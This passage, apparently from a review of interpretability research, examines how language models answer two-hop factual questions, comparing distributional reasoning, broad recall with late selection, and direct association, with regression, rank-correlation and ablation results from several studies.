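A second possible father from Rome makes Rome more likely under averaging, which treats the candidates as alternatives. Multiplying treats them more like conditions that must all hold, so a second father with a weight below 1 makes Rome less likely.

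The result is less predictable with real logits, which are not exactly log-probabilities. Adding 3 to the logit of every father leaves their weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences. But Rome's row has two ones and Paris's has only one, so Rome's logit rises by 6 and Paris's by 3. Rome is now the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.81. With ones and zeros in the matrix, the answer can depend on the general level of the logits, which is unrelated to who the father is.

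Averaging and the logit map also treat weak candidates differently. If a candidate's weight rises from 1 to 2 percent, averaging raises the probability of his birthplace by about one percentage point, while a logit map with a coefficient of 1 doubles the odds of that birthplace. Taken literally, the logit map gives weak candidates far more influence than a sensible guesser would.

However, a regression fits the coefficients to the data and usually adds a constant, which can hide the difference. With coefficients of 0.58 for B and 0.42 for C and a constant of 0.68, the logit formula gives Rome a score of 0.60, just as averaging does. The match holds only when the weights of B and C are close to those in this example. If B had a weight of 0.55 and C a weight of 0.05, the fitted formula would give Rome 0.40, level with Paris, while averaging would still give it 0.60. But if the weights vary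 little from one prompt to the next, the two rules are hard to tell apart. For capitals, where each country has its own answer, the rules agree even with coefficients of 1. A good linear fit between logits is therefore compatible with averaging, multiplying and rules in between.

### Fitting the matrix

The prompts come from Compositional Celebrities, a dataset that Press and colleagues had built for an earlier study of two-hop questions. Shalev and colleagues used 6,547 of them, divided into 14 types. The first hop is always the celebrity's birthplace. The second hop asks for one of the following:

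- the country's calling code, internet domain or numeric ISO code (a three-digit standard code);
- its capital, or its longitude or latitude, rounded down;
- the name, abbreviation or symbol of its currency;
- its name in Russian, Japanese, Urdu, Spanish or Estonian.

Each prompt ends with a lead-in such as "The calling code is +".

The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each prompt, they used the logit lens to read the activations of the 117 countries at every layer, and they recorded the logits of the possible final answers at the last layer. They then fitted a separate linear regression for each question type and layer. They tested each regression with five-fold cross-validation, fitting it on four fifths of the prompts and predicting the final logits for the rest. Each question type had about 470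 prompts on average, so each fit used roughly 370.

They measured the quality of the predictions with R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the actual logit of one final answer on prompt *k*, *ŷ* is the predicted logit, and *ȳ* is the average of *y* over all prompts. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than always predicting the average. At 0.5, the typical error is still 71 percent as large as it would be from always predicting the average. The researchers averaged R² over all possible final answers, so a wrong digit counts as much as the right one, and a high value requires the regression to predict the logits of all the digits, not just the one the model chooses.

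Two-thirds of the way through the layers, some of the results were:

| Second question | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling code | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Currency symbol | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Latitude | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Capital | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| ISO code | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Urdu name | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
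| Russian name | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Mean of all 14 types | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The mean is above 0.5 in every model, but the values vary widely between questions. In Llama 2 13B, the five questions about foreign names average only 0.35, against 0.70 for the other nine. The foreign-name questions also do worse in the other three models. Many countries have nearly the same name in Spanish as in English, yet the Spanish question reaches only 0.30 in Llama 2 13B, so the difficulty of the second hop isn't the only reason.

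A single retrieved country would also produce some correlation, because it differs from one celebrity to the next. To show that the countries matter for the final answer, the researchers compared them with another predictor, the logits of the final answers at earlier layers. If the model built up its answer without using the countries, these early logits should predict the final answer well. On average over the question types, the activations of the countries in the middle layers predicted it better. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since for calling codes it sets 117 countries against nine answers as predictors, but it suggests that information relevant to the answer appears as countries before it appears as answers.

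### From countries to final answers

The activations also change in the order that the hypothesis predicts. After the middle of the network, the logits of several countries rise together. The most relevant country often has a high probability at this stage, and is sometimes the most probable next token, even though "The calling code is +France" makes no sense. In the later layers, the countries' logits fall and those of the final answers rise. For the banana question in Llama 2 13B, the activations shift from colors to letters at around layer 30 of 40.

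A model that stopped before this change was complete would output the country itself, which is the "incomplete reasoning" mistake that Li and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B. Shalev and colleagues suggest that when a model gives a wrong capital, the active countries could show whether it retrieved the wrong country, or retrieved the right country but then the wrong city.

To find out where in the prompt this happens, the researchers ran an intervention on Llama 2 13B. They first recorded the probability of the model's top answer. Then they set the hidden states at every position except the last to zero at one layer, let the model continue from there, and recorded the probability of the same answer again:

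$$\text{intervention score} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{zeroed}}}{P_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A score near 1 means that the last token still depended on information from the rest of the prompt, and a score near 0 means that it no longer did. The average score fell sharply after layer 15 and was lowest from layer 25 onwards. The countries therefore rise at roughly the same stage as information arrives from other tokens. The change from countries to final answers comes later, when the last token takes in little information from other tokens, and the researchers attribute most of that change to the MLPs.

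This is the only causal intervention in their paper, and it changes positions rather than candidates. It locates the late computation at the last token but leaves open whether that computation uses the countries the lens shows there. Some newer evidence suggests it may not. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B for the capital of the country where a given city lies. Merin could read the unstated country at the last token, but replacing the whole hidden state at the point tested there did not change the answer.

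The lens also gives different results at different positions in the prompt. In the same Qwen model, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examined 1,302 works whose authors the model could name. At the end of "was written by", the author was among the ten most probable tokens for 78 percent of the works. At the end of the description in "The person who wrote … died in", the figure was at most 0.1 percent in every layer from 8 to 26. A set of countries at the last token therefore doesn't imply a similar set earlier in the prompt, where Biran and colleagues looked for the first hop.

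### Whether the order carries over

The regression does not test whether each country supports its own capital. Distributional reasoning claims that France supports "Paris" and Germany supports "Berlin", each according to how strongly that country is activated. But the regression can give any coefficient to any country, so it may predict the logit of "Paris" from Germany and Belgium.

To test this, Shalev and colleagues sorted the countries for each prompt from most to least active. Beside each country they put the final logit of its own correct answer, whether or not it was the right country for that celebrity. In the banana example, yellow, brown and green would stand beside *y*, *b* and *g*. They averaged these sorted lists over the prompts, kept the first ten places and calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two lists:

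$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*d* is the difference between an item's ranks in the two lists, and *n* is 10. The correlation is 1 if the lists have the same order, 0.99 if two neighbours swap places, and −1 if the order is reversed.

Shalev and colleagues consider this pattern an important argument for their view. They argue that when a model activates yellow, brown and green and then *y*, *b* and *g* in the same order, it is harder to claim that the letters are independent of the colors. A critic would have to explain why *b* comes second without referring to "brown". If the model activated only "yellow" and then *y*, the critic could say that both are attributes of bananas and that neither leads to the other.

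Two-thirds of the way through the layers, many of the correlations are nearly perfect, but some are far from it:

| Second question | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet domain | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Calling code | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Capital | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Currency symbol | 0.99 | −0.18 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Russian name | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.68 |
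| ISO code | 0.10 | −0.96 | 0.95 | −0.44 |

Of the 56 correlations across all 14 question types and four models, 33 are at least 0.90 and seven are negative. All seven negative correlations come from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

For ISO codes in Llama 2 7B, the correlation is strongly negative (−0.96), so more active countries tend to have lower final logits for their own codes. ISO codes are obscure, and a small model may not know many of them. That explanation is less convincing for capitals, where Llama 3 8B has a correlation of −0.10.

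In both cases the regression fit fairly well, with an R² of 0.64 for the ISO codes and 0.59 for the capitals. The countries' activations carried information about the final logits, but a more strongly activated country did not tend to give its own answer a higher logit. A high R² is therefore weaker evidence for distributional reasoning than a high rank correlation. The rank correlations favour the hypothesis for domains and calling codes in all four models, and for most questions in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Only four of the 14 correlations reach 0.90 in Llama 3 8B, so they don't support it as a general description of that model.

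Even the high correlations are each computed from ten pairs of means, so they don't show how often the order carried over for a single celebrity.

### Invented people and unknown tastes

Direct association relies on training text that connects the person with the final answer, and no such text exists for an invented person. Shalev and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini generate 100 names, such as Scarlett Evans and Finley Cooper, and asked all 14 questions about each, which gave 1,400 prompts without correct answers.

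They fitted each matrix on the real celebrities, using ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to make the fit less sensitive to peculiarities of the data, and then applied it unchanged to the invented people. For calling codes, R² was 0.68 in Mistral 7B and 0.61 in Llama 2 13B, where the original regression on real celebrities gave 0.86. The average over all question types ranged from 0.31 in Llama 3 8B to 0.45 in Mistral 7B. Some transfers almost failed, such as names in Urdu, where R² was 0.07 in Llama 2 7B and 0.06 in Llama 3 8B.

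On their reading, the model applies the same second step to whatever candidates the first step supplies, even when it is making the answer up. The result counts against one version of direct association, in which the model stores the final answer as an attribute of the person. If the model linked countries to calling codes only through such stored attributes, a matrix fitted on celebrities should be of little use for Scarlett Evans.

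But "Scarlett Evans" suggests an English-speaking country, and surnames on the list such as Garcia and Ramirez suggest others, so a name could activate likely countries and likely calling codes separately. Shalev and colleagues' results also do not fully support their conclusion that the reasoning process is independent of the training data. In Llama 2 13B, the average fit falls by about a third, from 0.58 to 0.38, for people about whom the model has learned nothing.

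Another experiment used the names of real people but asked about something the model was unlikely to have read. For 1,000 names from the celebrity dataset, the researchers asked for the color of the person's favorite fruit, the first letter of that fruit, and the first letter of the person's favorite vegetable. The intermediate answer is a fruit or a vegetable, so these prompts test whether the pattern extends beyond countries. The researchers fitted new matrices for these prompts, and R² ranged from 0.33 to 0.52 for fruit colors, from 0.27 to 0.44 for the first letters of fruits, and from 0.38 to 0.56 for the first letters of vegetables.

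These values are lower than those for most country questions, but stored links between a celebrity and a letter do not easily explain them. The model may still be guessing from a few common fruits for almost every celebrity.

### What the researchers leave open

Shalev and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their questions all have a similar structure, and other prompts might lead a model to use other strategies. Their method also needs one clear token for each candidate, which excludes categories such as years. Above all, they write that their analyses "do not show direct causality". They never weakened the model's representation of a rival country to see whether its answer changed.

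The choice of countries may matter as well. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tested models on questions with likely shortcuts removed. The best models could combine the two facts without writing anything down in 80 percent of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5 percent when it was a year. All 14 of the main question types in the 2024 experiments have a country as the intermediate answer, so they test the hypothesis where two-hop reasoning works unusually well. When the intermediate answer is a year, which the method can't cover, there may be little latent reasoning to explain.

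The models are also old. No one seems to have replicated the result on a model from 2025 or 2026, although *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that newer models are much better at this kind of task. In one of its tests, the prompt supplied every fact in tables and repeated both the tables and the question. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on chains of two or three facts and answered more than 75 percent of chains of four correctly. Because this test requires no recall, it shows that the model can chain facts but not how it handles rival candidates. A model that identifies the right country more reliably might have fewer active rivals, or it might have just as many, with less effect on its answer. The weak rank correlations in Llama 3 8B, the newest of the four models, give some reason to doubt that the original pattern would hold in newer models.

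### A linear link in larger models

The closest later work is *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* by Peng, An and colleagues (2025). They also fitted a matrix from one set of logits to another, in Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But they took the two sets from separate prompts, such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". They replaced X with about 10,000 words from the model's vocabulary, most of which are not people's names. They fitted the matrix on half of these words and tested it on the other half.

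The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual logits was 0.89 for cities and countries and 0.48 for fruits and colors. Squaring these gives about 0.79 and 0.23, which are roughly comparable to R². Despite the high correlation for cities and countries, only 42 percent of cities had their largest weight in the matrix on the right country. Indianapolis had its largest weight on India, presumably because the words look alike.

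Peng and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on new statements that some X lives in a certain city, then checked whether it gave the matching country. It did so in 54 percent of cases, against a baseline of under 1 percent. For fruits and colors, where the linear link was weaker, the figures were 12 and 7 percent. Where the matrix had a wrong entry, the model tended to learn the wrong country. For example, training it on Indianapolis also made India more likely.

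This makes it more plausible that a linear map between related categories is a real and fairly general property of language models, including models much larger than those of 2024. It also suggests a simpler source for the map. Peng and colleagues replaced all the deep layers of a model with an averaging step and a single small network, trained on matching sentences about cities and countries. After learning that a new person lived in Shanghai, this reduced model could predict that the person lived in China, and it succeeded on 98 percent of such tests. When they paired the cities with the wrong countries, success fell to 23 percent.

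They conclude that the link depends heavily on the vectors that represent the words. If the vectors for "Paris" and "France" are already related in the right way, the logits of cities and countries can move together without the model first finding a city and then looking up its country. Neither of their two prompts requires this two-step lookup.

### Several answers to one question

Evidence that models can recall many candidates at once also comes from questions with many correct answers, such as a request to list the cities of a country. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found across several datasets and models that the model first recalls all the answers, including those it has already given. Attention brings in information about the country, and the MLPs then raise the logits of its cities. Later, attention to the cities already listed lowers their logits, and the MLPs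 strengthen this effect.

These are one-hop questions, and every candidate is correct, so there is no doubt about which one the asker meant. The first stage still resembles what Shalev and colleagues describe, with a whole category of answers active together. The second stage fits their formula less easily, because the model suppresses cities depending on what it has already written, rather than only passing on every candidate in proportion to its strength.

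## The case for broad recall followed by late selection

In both the single-retrieval and distributional accounts, a model computes one or more intermediate answers before the final one. Liu and colleagues drop this order in their probabilistic recall-and-extract framework. They propose that early layers make many related facts available at once, sometimes including the final answer, and that later layers select from them. For a question about where someone's father was born, a model might raise the probability of Rome before it has identified the father.

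### Recall before the question is complete

Broad recall follows partly from how models process text. The prompts "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is" begin with the same tokens, and attention never passes information from later tokens to earlier ones. The hidden states at "Mozart's" are therefore identical in both prompts, so anything the model recalls there has to work for either question. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) compared the logits of the right and wrong relatives, such as Maria and Leopold, in Llama 2 7B. At the person's name, the right relative did not have the higher logit. At the relation word and the last token, it did in later layers.

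An experiment by Geva and colleagues suggests that the late selection depends on the early recall. In GPT-2, they gave later attention layers an earlier version of the subject's hidden state, from before the early MLPs had added most of the subject's attributes. The share of prompts in which attention extracted the answer fell by up to half.

This evidence concerns single facts, where the model cannot select until it has processed the relation. Liu and colleagues extend the idea to chains of facts, where the model might recall the end of the chain before the middle.

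### Final answers that appear first

If a model works through a chain one hop at a time, each intermediate answer should appear in an earlier layer than the answer that depends on it. Liu and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops that lists every intermediate answer. They used GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B and kept the questions for which a model got both the full question and every single fact right. With Patchscopes, they read the hidden states at the last token of the subject and the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each answer appeared. The averages were:

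| Model | Hops | Questions | First intermediate answer, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer appears at an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. A hidden state can draw only on lower layers, so if the final answer is present at layer 4, the model cannot have derived it from an intermediate answer that first forms at layer 5 or 6.

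The other five rows show no such inversion. Liu and colleagues also compare the final answer with later intermediate answers, which gives them more cases. On three-hop questions, for example, Llama 3's final answer appears at layer 4.64 and its second intermediate answer at 7.41. But they looked for intermediate answers at only two tokens, the subject and the last token. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the mother's name would be most likely to form at the word "mother", which is neither.

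Noise can also make an answer look early. When Patchscopes reads a shallow layer, the model may generate almost random text, which sometimes contains a common name such as a country. If that name happens to be the answer, a single match is enough to count as an early appearance. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how similar each generated text was to the question and discarded the least similar 90 percent. For the four-hop questions in Llama 3, this reduced the gap from 1.37 layers to 0.17. When they applied the same filter to each question separately, the gap was 0.78 layers. The first filter also moved the final answer's first appearance at the subject token from layer 4.6 to 10.3, which suggests that many of the earliest readings were accidents.

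Averages can also hide what happens in individual questions. Liu and colleagues found no inversion in the two-hop averages, but they also looked at individual cases in Llama 3 where both the first intermediate answer and the final answer were readable. Among these cases, the final answer came first in 37.2 percent of two-hop questions, 46.0 percent of three-hop questions and 69.8 percent of four-hop questions. Both answers were readable in less than half of the two-hop questions (258 of 609) and four-hop questions (116 of 275).

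If both readings were accidents, equally likely at every layer, the final answer would come first at most half the time. The two-hop rate is below half, so it is weak evidence that the order reverses. The four-hop rate is clearly above half, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 61 to 77 percent. Accidents could still explain the four-hop rate if four-hop questions end in a common name more often than they pass through one at the first hop.

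### Recall across layers and across tokens

Liu and colleagues distinguish two directions of recall. In vertical recall, the MLPs at one token add facts layer by layer, so the subject's hidden state moves from facts about the subject to facts further along the chain. In horizontal recall, the words read so far make certain answers likely at a later token, even if the model has not yet found the intermediate answers. The two can reinforce each other, since an intermediate answer found at the subject token also changes what later tokens can recall.

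Liu and colleagues write the probability of the final answer as a sum over paths:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *eₙ* is the final answer and *π* is a path from one to the other. Two paths are treated as dominant. In one, the model goes hop by hop, and its chance of success is the product of the chances for each hop. In the other, the model recalls the final answer directly.

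Direct recall should matter more in longer chains, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the hop-by-hop path has a weight of 0.6 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, while direct recall has a weight of 0.4 and succeeds half the time at any chain length. With two hops, the hop-by-hop path contributes 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.38 and direct recall contributes 0.20, about a third of the total. With four hops, the hop-by-hop path contributes only 0.25, and direct recall's share rises to 45 percent. In a weaker model, where each hop succeeds with probability 0.6, direct recall would supply 72 percent of the total for four hops.

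Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They replaced hidden states in a normal run with states corrupted by noise. In GPT-J, replacing shallow states at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject token did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the stronger model, replacing states at the last tokens had much less effect than replacing them at the subject. Changing deep attention outputs at the last token also had a clear effect that grew with the number of hops, which supports late selection.

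Liu and colleagues hypothesize that early recall at the last token acts like an intuition, a first guess that can influence the final choice. The experiment adds noise at the subject, so a corrupted state at the last token lacks information that normally travels there from the subject. The results therefore show that GPT-J uses this information early, but it may be something more general than the final answer, such as the fact that the subject is a French singer.

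The two kinds of evidence also come from different models, and neither model clearly provides both. In Llama 3, the final answer appears before the first intermediate answer, but the early states at the last token have little effect on the output. In GPT-J, these states do affect the output, but the final answer appears on average well after the first intermediate answer.

### Failures of recall and of selection

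Models fail more often to combine facts they know when the chain is longer. When GPT-J got every individual fact right, it still failed on 56 percent of two-hop questions and 81 percent of four-hop questions. For Llama 3, the figures were 41 and 59 percent.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why the model fails some questions. First, it does not recall enough of the later facts in its shallow layers. Patchscopes found the later answers less often in failed questions, especially at the last token. Second, attention in the deep layers does not select the final answer strongly enough, so the final answer sometimes remains no more readable than the intermediate ones. When the model lacked one of the individual facts, even the first intermediate answer was harder to read at the subject.

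The right answer is unsurprisingly less readable when the model is about to give a wrong one, and these comparisons do not show which failure came first. Back-patching, which sends a late hidden state through earlier layers again, does not settle the question either. Biran and colleagues took its success as a sign that the first hop finishes too late, whereas Liu and colleagues attribute its success to giving the shallow layers the recall they lacked.

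Yu and colleagues describe a more specific failure of selection. They gave Llama 2 7B 568 questions that link three people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model answered 52.3 percent correctly. For 42.4 percent, it gave the intermediate answer (Maria in this example), and for 5.3 percent, it applied the second relation to the subject (which here would give Mozart's own wife, Constanze).

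Yu and colleagues traced the second group to the word "mother". Its upper-layer states strongly promote "Maria", because at that point the model has processed only "Mozart's mother". In failed questions, this information reaches the last token at around layer 28 of 32. The remaining layers can still use it to raise the logit of "Leopold", but it raises the logit of "Maria" more. This agrees with the view that the second hop starts too late, but here the intermediate answer also competes with the final one. Their remedy, back attention, lets lower layers attend to upper-layer states from earlier tokens, and it improved accuracy in all four models they tested.

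### Links of one chain

Maria, Leopold and Constanze are competing outputs of the model, not rival candidates for Mozart's mother. A rival candidate would be another woman whom the model partly represents as his mother, and her husband would then receive some support as the final answer.

Liu and colleagues' readings have the same limit. They cover only the subject, the correct intermediate answers and the correct final answer, which are successive steps in one chain. In the example of the three possible fathers, this method would show when the right father and his birthplace appeared, but not whether the other two candidates were also active or whether that strengthened their birthplaces as possible answers.

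Their formula could describe rival candidates. With one path for each possible father, the sum becomes the averaging rule from that example. But the hop-by-hop path they write out contains only the correct intermediate answers. They put all remaining paths in a third term, which they do not analyse, and they do not estimate the weight of any path. A model could recall the final answer early and still use only one intermediate answer on the hop-by-hop path.

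Broad recall therefore has to get its support for many simultaneous candidates from elsewhere. The best evidence comes from questions with one hop.

### Adding up partial evidence

*Summing Up the Facts* examined how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, completes 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The output matrix is almost linear, so the researchers could split the logit of each possible answer into contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. They found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

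- Subject heads read the subject and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They often do so whatever the question is. With "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads read the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as Italy, Spain and France, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs raise a wide range of answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

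Only the correct answer receives strong support from both the subject and the relation. A model could identify multiples of six in the same way. One part adds a point if the number is divisible by two, another adds a point if it is divisible by three, and the model answers yes if the total is above 1.5, which requires both points.

Wrong answers with only one kind of support also rank high. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top three of the words the researchers checked are France, Belgium and Paris, in that order. Belgium is a country but doesn't have the Eiffel Tower, and Paris is the city where the tower stands.

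Across the dataset, subject heads supply 18 percent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLPs 30 percent. To test whether each kind matters, the researchers removed its direct contribution to the output and measured the loss, which rises as the correct answer becomes less probable. For some of the relations, the loss rose by these percentages:

| Relation | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
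|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport a person plays | 17 | 254 | 346 | 483 |
| Country of a landmark | 250 | 710 | 375 | 207 |
| Capital of a country | 67 | 206 | 91 | 223 |
| Main nutrient of a food | 191 | 11 | 69 | 189 |

For landmarks, the initial loss was 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 60 percent for the right country. Removing the relation heads reduced this probability to less than 2 percent, although these heads barely distinguish one country from another. They contribute by favouring countries over everything else.

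The researchers also swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different people. For sports, average performance stayed the same, as expected if these heads ignore the subject. The division is less clean in a larger model, Pythia 6.9B, where one head that reads only the relation raises the score of basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. In this model, some information about the subject therefore reaches the relation's tokens before the last token reads them.

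So a model can promote many candidate answers just because the question asks for a country or a sport. This could also explain some cases of layer-order inversion. If a four-hop question asks for a country, the last token's early-layer representation may favor several countries, and Patchscopes will sometimes decode the right one. That would still be broad recall, but it would depend little on the particular chain of facts.

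### Questions with several right answers

When a question asks for several answers, the model needs more than one of the candidates it recalls. Yan and Jia asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the lists without mistakes, such as 122 of Llama's 168 lists of cities, and examined the hidden state just before each answer.

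The MLPs support all three answers from the middle to the later layers, even before the model has written the first one. The model starts suppressing answers it has already listed at about layer 28 of 32. It therefore recalls the cities in parallel and selects among them late, even though it writes them one at a time.

Yan and Jia tested this account by adding noise to either the subject or the earlier answers, then restoring one part of the model at a time to its normal state. In both cases, restoring the most important parts raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55. Early MLPs mattered at the noisy tokens, while attention and late MLPs mattered at the last token. The next answer therefore depends on both the subject and the earlier answers.

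Blocking attention from the last token to the subject made the MLPs give less support to all three answers, so this support does not come only from a general preference for cities. Blocking attention to earlier answers made the MLPs suppress those answers less, as expected, but it also made them give less support to the new ones. Attending to an earlier answer such as "Beijing" apparently helps the model recall "Shanghai".

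Yan and Jia used one prompt wording for each model and dataset, and they tracked only the three answers the model went on to write. They also note that a late MLP may be strengthening an answer an earlier layer recalled, so it is hard to tell where recall ends. Still, the blocking experiments are good evidence that one subject can activate several answers at the same time.

### Several final answers from one intermediate answer

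Distributional reasoning requires several candidate countries to be active in the step before the capitals. Finding several active capitals does not establish this, because a single country can also activate several capitals.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where someone was born, and it has retrieved only France. The word "capital" raises the logits of Paris, Rome and Madrid by 3 each, and France raises the logit of Paris by another 2, for totals of 5, 3 and 3. If these are the only options, Paris has a probability of 0.79, and Rome and Madrid have about 0.11 each. A model that activated France, Italy and Spain in those proportions and averaged their capitals would give the same output.

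Yan and Jia's experiment shows another way for one item to produce many answers. When asked for a city in the country where someone was born, a model that has retrieved only China can promote Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou together, so the second hop produces several outputs from a single input.

The model might not need an intermediate answer. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that adding up separate contributions could explain how models complete "The largest church in the world is located in the city of" in one pass, but leaves this for future work. The description of the church could make some cities more likely and the word "city" could make others more likely, without the model first identifying the church.

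A boost from the question alone would be the same for every person, so it cannot explain why Shalev and colleagues found that the final logits vary from person to person along with the countries' activations. A single retrieved country could explain this only if France, for example, gave some support to related capitals such as Brussels as well as to Paris. Weakening Belgium's activation while leaving France's unchanged would separate the two explanations. The logit for Brussels should fall if its support comes through Belgium, but stay the same if the support comes from France or from the word "capital".

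## The case for direct association without an intermediate answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* gives an example of how a model can answer correctly while skipping the intermediate step. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model should answer the United States, because she was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But it could give this answer without having learned either fact, because she is American and many web pages mention her together with the United States.

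According to the direct association account, models reach many correct two-hop answers by associating the question directly with the final answer, without first finding an intermediate one. On this view, models sometimes do find an intermediate answer, but much less often than results on ordinary test questions suggest, and an intermediate answer visible inside the model may have played no part in producing the final one.

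### How the links form

If texts about Johansson often later mention the United States, a model trained on them learns to predict the United States after Johansson, regardless of how the two are connected.

A model can also associate the wording of a question directly with the answer. In the same paper, a model correctly answered "Albert Einstein" when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born (1921). It gave the same answer to the prompt "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to", which doesn't mention Balke, so it may simply have named the most famous laureate.

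### Signs of a shortcut

As the Balke example shows, the simplest test is to remove part of the question and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Biran and colleagues filtered their questions this way. The test detects answers that a model can guess from part of the question, but the model may still work out those answers when it has the full question.

Another sign of direct association is a correct two-hop answer from a model that gets one of the single facts wrong. If a model names the wrong father but the right birthplace, it seems to have answered without first identifying the father. However, distributional reasoning can produce the same result. In the example of the three possible fathers, the strongest candidate was A, born in Paris, but the three together favored Rome. If the real father is B, who was born in Rome, a model that weighs all its candidates will name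 the wrong father and still give the right city.

Researchers can also change one stored fact and see whether the two-hop answer changes to match. If a model is taught that someone is now a citizen of Japan but still names her old country's head of state, it may be using a direct link between the two people that the edit did not change. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work by Ju and colleagues that traced such failures to "shortcut neurons", which connect the first and last items in the chain.

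*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* offers another explanation for many of these failures. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training) on a new fact, Qwen2.5 7B could state the fact, but its hidden state at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of [person]" was usually still closer to the old country than to the new one. Replacing this hidden state with the model's normal representation of the new country raised accuracy on the two-hop questions from 21–28 percent, depending on the training method, to about 55 percent. The replacement would have had no effect if the model relied only on a direct link, so getting the old answer after an edit is weak evidence of such a link.

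The remaining method is to search the training text for documents that mention the subject and the answer together. This checks for the cause of the shortcut, but developers rarely publish their training text.

### Questions with the shortcuts removed

SOCRATES, the question set in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, combines several of these precautions. The researchers started with about 100,000 questions built from Wikidata. They dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared together, including under alternative names, in any of about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections. Where the intermediate answer was a country, they also dropped subjects whose names suggested it, such as the University of Washington. After they reduced the number of questions about years, 7,232 questions remained in the set.

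They then tested 41 models. For each model, they removed questions that it could answer from a partial prompt, and answers in which it wrote out the intermediate step. Among the questions where the model knew both single facts, they calculated the share of two-hop questions it got right. The two best models scored as follows:

| Intermediate answer | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
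|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including city and university | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it got 92.8 percent right overall, so the low scores do not come from missing knowledge.

The researchers also built a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but no precautions against shortcuts, and average scores on it were about three times as high. This is the best support for the view that ordinary tests mostly measure direct association, although removing shortcuts may also have made the questions harder in other ways. People whose names never appear near the answer are likely to be more obscure, and a model may represent them less clearly even when it knows the facts.

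The result for countries suggests the opposite. The best models answered more than four fifths of these questions without any link the researchers could find. When they extended the search to pages indexed by Google, scores fell on average by only 3 percent of their original value. But the set is small and rather narrow. National anthems account for 123 of the 166 questions, and only 28 questions start from a person.

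The researchers do not know why countries and years differ so much. They speculate that training text combines facts about countries more often than facts about years. A writer may well mention the anthem of an athlete's home country, but has little reason to mention who won the Nobel Prize in the year the athlete was born. This would fit the result in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where a small model could use a fact in the second hop only if that fact had appeared in two-hop training questions. Nobody has tested the explanation on the training of a large model.

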